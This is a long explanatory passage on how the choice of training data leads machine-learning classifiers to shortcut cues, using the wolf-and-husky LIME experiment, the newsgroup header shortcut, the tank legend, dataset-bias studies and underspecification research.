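# Does the choice of training data determine what a machine-learning model learns? The wolf-and-husky case and the evidence since

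## What was done in the wolf-and-husky experiment?

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that tells wolves from dogs, a programmer collects photographs, attaches the right answer (the *label*) to each, and runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until the model's outputs match the labels. The labelled photographs are the *training set*. A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and a *feature* is any property of the input that it can use to sort them, such as the brightness of a patch of pixels, the outline of an ear, or the presence of snow.

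A classifier ultimately has to be accurate on new photographs. Researchers usually estimate this accuracy by scoring the classifier on a *held-out test set*, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training, most often by splitting one collection at random. A good score is evidence that the classifier has not just memorised its training photographs, but it does not show which features the classifier relies on. If every wolf in the collection stands on snow, so does every wolf in the test set, and a classifier that only detects snow can still score well.

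*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is mainly about LIME, a technique that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction by blanking out parts and recording how the output changes. Near the end of the paper, the researchers test whether LIME helps people spot a bad classifier, using one they built to tell wolves from huskies. The example has since become a standard illustration of how training data can affect a model.

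### Twenty photographs

The experimenters hand-picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The label "wolf" therefore went with both the animal's body and the snow. The body is what makes the label right, so it is called the *core feature*. Snow is a *shortcut feature*, which goes with the label in the training set but need not do so elsewhere. A classifier could get every training example right by detecting snow and ignoring the animals.

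The experimenters did not train a neural network on these pictures. They passed each one through Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, and read off the numbers at its first max-pooling layer. This is an early stage of the network, where it condenses its first crude measurements of the image by keeping only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. On those numbers they fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use. It multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

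p(wolf) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training finds values for w and b that give high probabilities to the wolves and low ones to the huskies. This training did not change Inception, so the classifier learned from the 20 photographs only how to weight measurements that Inception's earlier training on other pictures had fixed.

Ribeiro and colleagues then ran the classifier on 60 further images. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The classifier may have been responding only to brightness in the lower part of the frame, which a person would describe as snow. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this behaviour in one sentence, without giving an accuracy figure for the 60 images or a count of exceptions.

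### What the students noticed

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The experimenters wanted people who already had some notion of a *spurious correlation*, an association between a shortcut feature and a label in a particular dataset.

Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The two errors were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky on snow, which it called a wolf. The students then answered whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches of each image that most influenced the prediction, and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators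 read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the model might be using.

Before the explanations 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who mentioned snow went from 12 to 25.

After seeing only ten predictions, two of them wrong, 17 students already did not trust the classifier. Twelve had already thought of snow, though all of them had other guesses as well. An attentive viewer could suspect the background from these ten photographs, because the predictions followed it in every case and both errors occurred where the animal was not against its usual background. An ordinary sample from a collection in which snow and wolves always go together would not have contained these revealing errors. The other 15 students, despite their training, looked at the same ten photographs and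 did not mention the background.

The test is weak evidence for the value of explanations, and its authors say that their sample is small. The same people also answered the same questions about the same photographs twice, always without explanations first, so some of the change may come from a second look. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to a later study with the same order in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and it applies equally here. They criticise the 2016 test itself for lacking a control for the possibility that any picture shown beside the photograph, informative or not, makes people pay closer attention.

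In their own experiment, they corrected both faults. They trained a classifier from the Inception family on a similar biased set of huskies and wolves and recruited 242 people online for this part of the study. Each person saw only one kind of material: the model's predictions alone, the predictions with one of six kinds of explanation, or the predictions with a sham explanation, which was a map of visually striking regions unrelated to the classifier. Participants studied five examples at a time and then guessed the model's answers for seven new photographs shown without explanations. The model misidentified the animal in half of the examples, so that someone who merely recognised wolves would score about 50%.

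After three rounds, people who had seen only the model's predictions correctly guessed its answer 62.9% of the time. The figure was 84.1% with Grad-CAM, a technique that colours the regions of an image most responsible for the output, and 61.4% with the sham map, so extra attention does not account for the gain. Three of the six techniques did significantly better than no explanation. Colin and colleagues call this consistent with the 2016 result, which seems right for the general claim that explanations can help people discover that a model is using the background. However, LIME was not among the six techniques, so the study does not show how well it would have done under the stricter design.

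### What the design leaves open

The classifier matters more than the students for the question of what determines what a model learns, but the experiment supports less on this question than people usually take from it. The experimenters made two choices that could each have pushed the classifier towards snow. They selected the photographs, and they described them using measurements from an early layer of Inception, which registers edges and patches of colour more readily than whole animals. They report no second classifier that would separate the effects of these choices. They could have kept the 20 photographs and taken the measurements from a late layer, or kept the early layer and used photographs with half the wolves on grass. If the late-layer classifier had relied on the animals, the early-layer features would probably explain much of the original result. If it had still relied on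 snow, the case that the photographs were responsible would be stronger.

In the training photographs, both the snow and the wolves' bodies coincided perfectly with the label. There were only 20 photographs, each described by many thousands of numbers, so a great many weightings of those numbers would classify all 20 correctly. The training set provides no basis for choosing among them. Something else determined which weighting the model learned, and the experiment was not designed to identify it.

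The authors state that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to see whether people would detect it. They needed a classifier that went wrong in a known way, so it was sensible to set everything up to make it rely on snow.

A later attempt to repeat the experiment does not separate the two choices either. Van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, could not get the original photographs or settings and assembled a new collection from Google Images, with ten training and five test photographs of each animal. The new classifier was again a logistic regression, but it used the pixels' raw colour values, which are even cruder than Inception's first measurements. It classified only seven of the ten test photographs correctly, although they had the same built-in bias. LIME's explanations highlighted snowy areas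 in two of the three pictures examined, one of which showed a husky on snow that the classifier labelled a wolf. For the third, a husky without snow, LIME gave every patch a weight of zero and so highlighted nothing.

In the thesis, LIME also marked the animal's brown leg in the wolf photograph. Van Busschbach went back to the training pictures and found that all the wolves were brown and that most had some part of the body at about that spot in the frame. Snow was the only stated criterion for selecting the photographs, but a classifier working on pixel positions could use these other shared features just as well. So even a dataset built around one known shortcut may contain others.

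### An error that nobody staged

The 2016 paper also contains a case, far less discussed than the wolves, in which the misleading cue was there by accident. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell "Atheism" from "Christianity" using the words of messages from two groups in 20 newsgroups, a widely used collection of messages from online discussion groups. It reached 94% accuracy on the held-out test set. LIME then showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class.

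The held-out test set could not expose this because it came from the same messages and had the same quirk, so a classifier that had learned the header still scored well on it. According to Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (2016), "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the test examples too, and only twice in the Christianity class.

To test the classifier on text from another source, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, not much better than guessing. They also trained the same kind of classifier on a version of the messages from which they had removed many of the words that would not be useful for classifying other text. This second classifier scored 69.0% on the web pages, but its held-out accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 94.0% for the first. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant picking the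 one that did worse on the web pages.

The wolf-and-husky experiment has no comparison like this one, in which the learning method stayed the same, the data changed, and the classifier's behaviour on outside examples changed too. It is still an imperfect test of data selection, since deleting words from messages is different from choosing other messages, and the 69% result is modest. But the dataset was a public benchmark that nobody had designed to mislead. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had published classifiers for this task without realising that they would not work on other texts.

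### How the staged error became an accident

Most retellings of the wolf-and-husky experiment leave out that the authors included the snow on purpose. An early example comes from the University of California, Irvine, where Singh, one of the three authors, was by then an assistant professor. After he described the classifier in a public talk in July 2017, UCI Applied Innovation reported that one of his students had made it in a few hours, that it "seemed to work—at first", and that it had only learned to recognise snow. The report does not mention that the snow was deliberate. A shorter UCI notice, *Husky or wolf?* (2017), ends with the apparent success, and the snow appears only in the full story.

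An article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk from June of the same year describes a neural network that learned to tell the animals apart by snow and grass, again presenting this as a plain mistake. The story had changed further by 2021, when an article on explainable AI from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States opened with scientists whose program seemed to have learned the difference but then "failed miserably" on a new batch of photographs. In this version, the program failed because most of the huskies had been indoors and most of the wolves outdoors. The original paper doesn't report an unexpected failure on new photographs or mention indoor huskies.

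The experimenters set the classifier up to fail, which let them measure how many people notice such a failure. The classifier shows that the failure is possible, but it is no evidence of how often ordinary ways of collecting photographs produce classifiers like it. An accidental failure would have been some evidence of that.

### The network that learned the weather

In the usual version of a similar, older story, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers trained it on half of 200 photographs, and it classified the other half without a mistake. The Pentagon then tried it on its own photographs and got results no better than chance. It turned out that in the original collection, the tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

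The tank story probably never happened, though it is an excellent illustration of why a held-out test set can mislead. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects versions going back to the early 1990s and finds that they differ on nearly everything. In some, the weather is reversed, with the tanks in sunshine. In one, the network distinguishes NATO tanks in Arizona from Warsaw Pact tanks on the steppe. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, told it in 2011 as a story about two rolls of film that had been developed differently. In some versions the network already fails on the held-out photographs, which would be a different kind of failure. The citations, where there are any, lead back to other retellings. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, had also looked for the source and found a 1998 version that includes a warning that the story may be apocryphal.

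The most likely origin is a question from an audience member. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network trained to detect tanks. He recalled standing up and saying that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone checked this.

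Gwern connects the talk with work that Laveen Kanal and a colleague did on aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Kanal said the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no public rebuttal followed. A report on the project's preliminary studies describes a processing step that removes overall brightness from the images, which would mean Fredkin's objection did not apply. It is a conjecture that this was the work Fredkin heard about, and his own account relies on a memory half a century old. The case against the story rests mainly on the missing source and the contradictions between versions, which is about the strongest evidence one can expect that something did not happen.

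Like the husky story, the tank story was repeated without its caveat. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of artificial intelligence, introduced it in a 1992 article as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same passage in a book that year, without those words.

A model makes a "Clever Hans" error when it gets the right answers from the wrong cue. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic before audiences in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps approached the right number. Pfungst also showed that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer.

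## How can the choice of data make the wrong cue look right?

In the wolf-and-husky experiment, every training photograph of a wolf had snow in it and no photograph of a husky did. A less reliable cue can also mislead a model, and a hypothetical dataset with round numbers shows why.

### Four thousand photographs

Suppose a collector has 4,000 photographs, 1,000 for each combination of wolf or husky with snow or no snow. Half of the photographs with snow show wolves and half show huskies, so snow does not help identify the animal. She then keeps 2,000 of them: 950 wolves on snow, 50 wolves off snow, 50 huskies on snow and 950 huskies off snow. She changes only which photographs are in the collection, without retouching any or labelling them wrongly. This is *data selection*, which covers any choice, deliberate or not, that determines which examples enter the training set.

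A model could use either of two rules to tell the animals apart. The snow rule labels a photo "wolf" if there is snow and "husky" if there is none. The body rule uses the animal's shape. Some huskies look a lot like wolves, so the body rule is right only 90% of the time, but it is equally accurate on every background.

| Group | Before selection | After selection | Snow rule | Body rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
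| Wolf on snow | 1,000 | 950 | always right | 90% right |
| Wolf off snow | 1,000 | 50 | always wrong | 90% right |
| Husky on snow | 1,000 | 50 | always wrong | 90% right |
| Husky off snow | 1,000 | 950 | always right | 90% right |
| Accuracy of the snow rule | 50% | 95% | | |
| Accuracy of the body rule | 90% | 90% | | |

Selection has raised the snow rule's accuracy from chance to 95%, so the body rule now looks worse, although it is as accurate as before. The snow rule overtakes the body rule once more than 90% of the kept photographs show either a wolf on snow or a husky off it.

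Testing on held-out photographs does not help. If the collector sets aside 400 of her 2,000 photographs at random, they will include about 190 wolves and 10 huskies on snow, and 10 wolves and 190 huskies off it. The snow rule will score about 95% on them and the body rule about 90%. The body rule would score higher in fewer than one random split in a hundred, and even less often with a larger test set from the same collection.

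Ribeiro and colleagues created a similar situation with text, using much weaker cues. They added ten artificial features to product reviews labelled positive or negative. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of classifiers until they found a pair whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. No one could have told from validation accuracy which classifier was better. Because they kept only pairs that met this condition, the experiment does not show how common such pairs are.

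### Training risk and deployment risk

A *distribution* is a population together with the frequencies of the things in it. The selected photographs represent one distribution, and the photographs that the finished classifier will have to sort may come from another. The *risk* of a rule f on a distribution D is the share of errors to expect from it there. With four groups of photographs, this is a weighted sum:

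R_D(f) = Σ_g D(g) · e_g(f)

D(g) is the share of group g in the distribution, and e_g(f) is the rule's error rate within that group. Suppose that in deployment the four groups are equally common, as in the original 4,000. For the snow rule this gives

R_train = 0.475·0 + 0.025·1 + 0.025·1 + 0.475·0 = 0.05

R_deploy = 0.25·0 + 0.25·1 + 0.25·1 + 0.25·0 = 0.50

For the body rule, both risks are 0.10. Each group's error rate is the same in both lines, and only the weights differ.

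Most training methods look for the rule with the lowest average error on the training set, an approach called *empirical risk minimisation*. The score on a held-out test set estimates R_train, the expected error on data from the same distribution as the training set. It estimates R_deploy, the expected error on the data the model meets in use, only if the two distributions are the same, and the collected data cannot establish that they are.

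*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how consistently this misleads text classifiers. The researchers used three large collections (book reviews, news articles and film plots) and created a misleading cue in each of them in three different ways. One way was to keep or drop texts, as a data collector might, so that some feature agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. They compared ordinary training with *invariant risk minimisation*, a method that penalises a classifier if its outputs would need different adjustments to fit the two halves best. Both methods fitted the same simple classifier to the same measurements of the text.

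On held-out text from the training distribution, ordinary training scored higher than the other method in all nine set-ups, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the cue, ordinary training scored lower in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A complete reversal is harsher than most changes a classifier would meet in use, so these figures don't predict the size of losses in practice. But anyone who chose between the two methods by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse one for the reversed data in all nine set-ups.

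### The best answer for the selected data

A cleverer method that combined both cues might still make the mistake. To check, we can work out how the *Bayes-optimal classifier* would label an animal that looks like a husky and stands on snow. This classifier is the rule with the fewest expected errors on a given distribution, so no method can beat it on that distribution.

Of the 950 selected wolves on snow, 10% look like huskies, which makes 95. Of the 50 huskies on snow, 90% look like huskies, which makes 45. The odds are therefore 95 to 45, or 19 to 9, in favour of a wolf, a probability of about 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same result by multiplying the odds before seeing anything (even, since there are 1,000 of each animal) by the evidence from each cue:

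odds of wolf = 1 × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 19 × 1/9 = 19/9

The multiplication is valid because the body rule's errors do not depend on the background. In the original 4,000 photographs, animals that looked like this one and stood on snow would have been wolves in 100 cases and huskies in 900, so the best answer there is "husky", with 90% confidence.

When the two cues conflict, the best answer for the selected data is "wolf" for a husky-like animal on snow and "husky" for a wolf-like animal off snow. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore gives the same answer as the snow rule on every photograph. The animal's shape affects only how confident the classifier should be, which is about 68% when the cues conflict and over 99% when they agree.

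Calling a husky on snow a wolf is thus the statistically correct answer for the selected data. The error comes from how the photographs were chosen, not from too little training or from memorising, so a larger network or more photographs chosen in the same way would not remove it. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) make the same point about medical images. They write that a "perfect" model, with no errors on its training data or on validation data from the same distribution, would still reflect the bias of the dataset.

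This result depends on body shape being right 90% of the time. If it were right 96% of the time, its odds of 24 to 1 would outweigh the snow's 19 to 1, and the best answer would be "husky". If body shape were always right, snow would not affect the Bayes-optimal classifier's answer, although a trained model may still rely on a shortcut.

### How collections acquire such cues

Few collectors deliberately choose photographs of wolves on snow. The same table of 2,000 photographs can come about in several ways, and it helps to draw each as arrows from causes to effects.

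In the invented example, arrows run from both the animal and the background to whether the collector keeps the photograph. Statisticians call a variable with two arrows pointing into it a *collider*. Animal and background are unrelated in the full 4,000 photographs but associated among those that passed the filter. According to *DISCO* (2025), a paper on removing bias from trained networks, this usually happens implicitly during data collection.

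The filter also determines whether snow is associated with wolves or with huskies. If a website rejected only photographs of huskies without snow, 3,000 of the 4,000 photographs would remain, and every one without snow would show a wolf. A model trained on these would learn to treat the absence of snow as a sign of a wolf.

The choice of data can create a correlation between two things that no physical process connects. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) demonstrates this with the binary digits of π and e. If we compare the two numbers position by position and keep only the positions where the digits are not both 1, every remaining 1 in π is paired with a 0 in e, though neither number influences the other.

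Filtering on an outcome is a common way that the choice of data makes the wrong cue look right. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes this in AI agents that store records of their earlier attempts at tasks. If both the outcome of an attempt and some irrelevant property of it affect whether the record is stored, the two will be correlated among the stored records. An agent that consults those records may then treat the property as a reason for success.

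The wrong cue can also look right when a collector gathers each class from its own source, such as wolf photos from a wildlife archive and husky photos from pet owners' albums. The label then determines the source, and the source determines the background, the framing, the file format and much else. In the 20 newsgroups collection, for example, the label "Atheism" means only that a message came from a particular discussion group. Anything peculiar to that group's messages becomes a cue, which is why the classifier in the 2016 paper did so much worse on new web pages than on held-out messages. Removing many of the useless words narrowed the gap to almost 20 points. Part of the difficulty is that messages from one source can share many such cues. Ribeiro and colleagues found that, even without the message headers, the classifier picked out the names of people who posted often. They also cite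 a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was closely correlated with the diagnosis, an example of data leakage.

A third pattern is a *common cause*. A photographer who works in a northern park in winter will photograph wolves and snow, and one who works in a city in summer will photograph huskies and grass. Arrows run from the place to the animal and from the place to the background, but not between the animal and the background. Within either place, snow may be no help in predicting the animal, so a collector can discover the problem by looking at each place separately, but only if she has recorded the place.

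In medicine, the shared cause is often age rather than place. Age affects the size of organs and contributes to some diseases, as Risser, Picard and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases*. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives an example from simulated housework. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves old records that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The type of task determines both the records retrieved and the right action, but the agent can learn to go to the microwave whenever a record mentions one.

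Annotators can create a cue through their habits. Someone labelling thousands of photographs may glance at a blurred grey animal on snow and type "wolf". The background then directly influences the recorded label, as the animal does. This is worse than the other cases in one respect, because the same annotators label the held-out set, so a model that reproduces their habit is marked correct. When annotators write the examples themselves, the label influences the text instead. A person who has to write a sentence contradicting another will often use a word like "not", and Grunenwald and colleagues list negation words among the shortcuts that text classifiers are known to exploit.

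Whether a model learns a labelling bias depends on what information the images contain. Jones and Glocker divided the patients in medical image collections into two groups by sex, age, race or skin type, then relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. Models trained on these labels became significantly less accurate only where a classifier could readily tell from the image which group a patient belonged to. Chest X-rays revealed a patient's sex with a score of up to 0.986, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Photographs of the retina in one collection gave only 0.642. Where the group was hard to identify from the image, the models had to treat all patients alike, and the correct labels of the other patients mostly outweighed the false ones.

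Recording equipment adds cues that people rarely notice. Every digital image passes through a sensor, some processing and usually compression, and each step leaves traces. If a clinic photographs healthy skin with one camera and suspicious skin with another, the label determines which camera is used, and the camera leaves its trace in the image. If a specialist hospital has both sicker patients and a newer scanner, the hospital is a common cause of the diagnosis and the scanner's trace in the image.

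Controlled laboratory conditions can make the wrong cue look even more reliable. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) reports a network that recognised people in a set of portraits, Yale Faces B, with accuracy far above chance, although it was given only a square of 20 by 20 pixels from the top left corner of each picture, which did not contain the face. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a comparison of many image collections in which such pieces of background always allowed better than chance accuracy. Accuracy was further above chance for collections photographed under controlled conditions than for those gathered from the web. One likely reason is that a photographer who takes all the pictures of one object in a single session gives them the same light and backdrop.

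Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter in practice. Jones and Glocker argue that each mechanism may need its own remedy, whereas *DISCO* argues that one method can deal with all of them as long as the relationship the model is meant to learn is stable. The results of Grunenwald and colleagues lend some support to the second view, since invariant risk minimisation resisted all three kinds of artificial cue. However, the method needs training data in which the strength of the cue varies, which the experimenters had arranged. This will be hard for someone who does not know how the cue got into their data.

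### Three different faults

People often call all such datasets "biased" or "unrepresentative", but the words cover at least three situations that call for different responses.

The 2,000 selected photographs are a *confounded* sample, in which every group is present but wolves are mostly on snow and huskies mostly off it. A collector who knows this and has recorded the backgrounds can correct it by counting each of the 100 rare photographs 19 times. This brings all four groups to 950, and the snow rule's accuracy drops back to 50%. However, 50 photographs of huskies on snow now stand in for 950, so any accidental feature of those 50 also gains weight.

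No such correction is possible when a sample *lacks a group* altogether. Suppose the collector has balanced the backgrounds perfectly, so that they no longer mislead, but has no photographs of black wolves. A model may still fail on black wolves because it has no examples to learn from, and weighting can't help when there are no photographs to weight. Risser and colleagues define the two faults mathematically. When a group is poorly sampled, its images and labels have a different distribution from the whole. With confounding, the label depends on some outside variable even when the image is fixed. They correctly give the wolves and huskies of 2016 as an example of confounding, but those 20 photographs also had missing groups, since they showed no wolves off snow and no huskies on it.

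In the remaining case, the sample is representative. If 95% of wolves in a country live on snow and 95% of huskies do not, a collector who photographs 1,000 of each at random will get about 950 wolves and 50 huskies on snow, and 50 wolves and 950 huskies off it, which is the same table as before. The snow rule will be right 95% of the time in that country, and forcing the model to use body shape alone would double its errors, from 5% to 10%. The correlation is real but unstable. After a few warm winters, or across a border, the rule could fail badly, and collecting a larger or more faithful sample of the present would not prevent this.

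Because the table is identical in both cases, no analysis of the 2,000 photographs can determine whether they are a confounded sample or a representative one. Jones and Glocker call the general version of this the "no fair lunch" problem. For any training set, one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit the data equally well, and a model that is appropriate under one will be inappropriate under another. They also prove that a family of methods that strip information about a patient's group out of a model cannot improve predictions when the test data have the same distribution as the training data, so removing a cue helps only if the cue will stop being useful.

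A purely statistical definition has the same limit, because it picks out every cue in the data without distinguishing the wrong ones. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as any pair of label and attribute for which the label's probability given the attribute differs from its overall probability. Snow meets this definition because it raises the probability of a wolf from 50% to 95%, but a wolf-like body also meets it, because it raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

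Deciding whether a cue is wrong takes knowledge from outside the data. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a set of chest X-rays in which a disease is more common among the men than the women. The reason could be physiological, or the healthcare system could have treated the two groups differently, and someone who knows the field has to find out which. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that if the difference is biological, it may even be right to encourage a model to use it.

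### Can a classifier name the dataset?

If images from the same source share distinctive features, a classifier should be able to tell which dataset an image comes from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a simple classifier to name the dataset, using 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets, most of them intended to be as varied as possible. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added training images.

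Some of this was to be expected, because some datasets contained mostly street scenes and others mostly single objects. So they repeated the test using only cars cropped from the pictures in five datasets. The classifier still named the right dataset for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% by guessing. Side views were especially common in one dataset, and racing cars in another.

They also checked whether the differences hurt a model's performance on an ordinary task. Classifiers trained on one dataset to find images with cars averaged 53.4% on new images from that dataset and 27.5% on images from the others. These scores are average precision, which rewards ranking the images with cars above the rest. Some test sets are easier than others, which distorts individual comparisons, but the drop also appears when the test set stays fixed. On images from ImageNet, for example, the classifier trained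 on ImageNet scored 57.4%, and those trained elsewhere averaged 29.4%.

Datasets have since become thousands of times larger. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test with three web collections: YFCC (photos from Flickr), CC (web images paired with text) and DataComp (images from a general web crawl). After training on a million images from each, a modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, were right 45.4% of the time.

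As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise small training sets, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance. So the network that told the three web collections apart had found a real difference between them. Results for other combinations suggest that the difference comes from how people gathered the images. Of the 20 trios that can be drawn from six datasets, 16 gave accuracy above 80%. The other four are the only trios that contain both DataComp and LAION, two datasets built from the same web crawl.

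Researchers dispute what the network had found. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and altered the colours. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, so they concluded that technical traces were not the main factor. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) that these treatments leave one trace intact. The three collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves patterns that depend on the original size. They gave their classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size more typical of DataComp than of the other two collections, and the classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When they shrank all photographs to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them again, accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%.

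They then grouped the images by content, using a network trained without labels to describe pictures, and found that the groups matched the datasets for only 46.95% of images. They concluded from this that the datasets differ far less in content than Liu and He suggested.

The textures are good evidence that image size matters a lot. The evidence that the datasets don't differ in content is weaker. An accuracy of 70% is still twice what guessing would achieve, and shrinking an image destroys some of its content along with the technical traces. Grouping can also miss subtle differences, because an algorithm that sorts pictures into three groups may separate landscapes from products instead. A simple classifier trained on the same descriptions with the dataset names reached 66.9%, so either some differences in content remain or the descriptions still contain technical traces.

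If each class comes from a separate source, it makes little difference who is right, because either kind of mark would serve as a cue. Medical images show how strong the mark can be. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public collections, converted them to the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markings from the machine often appear. A network identified the correct collection for 99.3% of new images. Accuracy was still 88.6% when the network was given only the outlines of the organs, as white lines on black. Dack and Dai point out that if each collection stood for a different disease, telling the diseases apart would be trivial. The four collections overlap in the diseases they cover, which limits how far a model trained on all of them could diagnose by source.

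Mixing sources within each class is an obvious precaution, and Liu and He have some evidence that mixing helps more generally. They trained a network without labels on each of six web datasets and measured how well it performed on new images from all six. Every network did best on images from the dataset it had learned from. A network trained on the same total number of images, using one sixth of each dataset, had the best average performance, though it was never the best on any single dataset.

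## When several cues fit the data, what decides which one is learned?

In the previous section's selected photographs, snow predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and body shape only 90%, so the Bayes-optimal classifier followed the snow. In many tasks, however, the core feature always predicts the label correctly. For example, hair colour determines whether the person in a portrait is blond, so the best possible rule can ignore the rest of the picture. Models trained for such tasks often rely on the rest of the picture anyway. The data do not require this, so part of the explanation must lie in how the models learn.

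### More rules than evidence

Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers for each photograph, x1 for snow and x2 for body shape, and both are +1 for every wolf and −1 for every husky. It computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 and answers "wolf" if the sum is positive. Any two weights with a positive total classify every photograph correctly. The weights (1, 0) use only snow, (0, 1) use only body shape, and (3, −2) count a wolf-like body as evidence against a wolf. More photographs of the same kind, however many, would not eliminate any of these pairs, but a single photograph of a wolf off snow would eliminate (1, 0) and (3, −2).

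Training still has to return one pair of weights. *Inductive bias* is whatever in the model or training method leads it to one rule over another that fits the data equally well. The usual method here is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally because x1 and x2 are equal. If the snow measurement, x1, is +10 or −10 instead, it carries the same information, but each step changes w1 ten times as much as w2. Since x1 is also ten times larger than x2, snow contributes a hundred times as much to the sum as the body does, and the classifier calls every wolf that isn't on snow a husky.

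D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their first example is a simulated epidemic. In the standard model they use, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits a growth rate of 0.2 as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2 does. When they fitted the model to early counts, they found solutions that matched the counts identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The solution that training returned depended on the starting value of D.

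D'Amour and colleagues found a second example in real genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model predicting a trait can use any one of a cluster in place of the others. They used the records of mostly British volunteers to build 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye, each from a different choice of variants. The models did about equally well on held-out British volunteers, but their accuracy varied far more on people classed as non-British. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on the British group was almost no help in finding one that did well on the non-British group.

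They then trained image, text and medical networks repeatedly, changing only small details such as the *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Fifty networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers ran *stress tests* on each group of networks, using inputs designed to reveal what a model relies on. They report that the models within a group differed in every application they studied, though they call some of this evidence subtle.

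These differences are hard to explain by the data alone. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if the only problem were a conflict between the training data and the intended use, two identically trained models should show the same defects. Chance cannot be the whole explanation either, because networks often learn the same kind of cue repeatedly.

### Texture before shape

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people go mainly by shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the risk of relying on texture with a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's than like other cats'. Texture works well enough on most photographs that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal which cue a network uses.

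Networks' preference for texture over shape depends partly on how much of the image the texture fills. In 2022 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. The texture also covered the background. As the researchers faded the background, the networks classified by shape more often.

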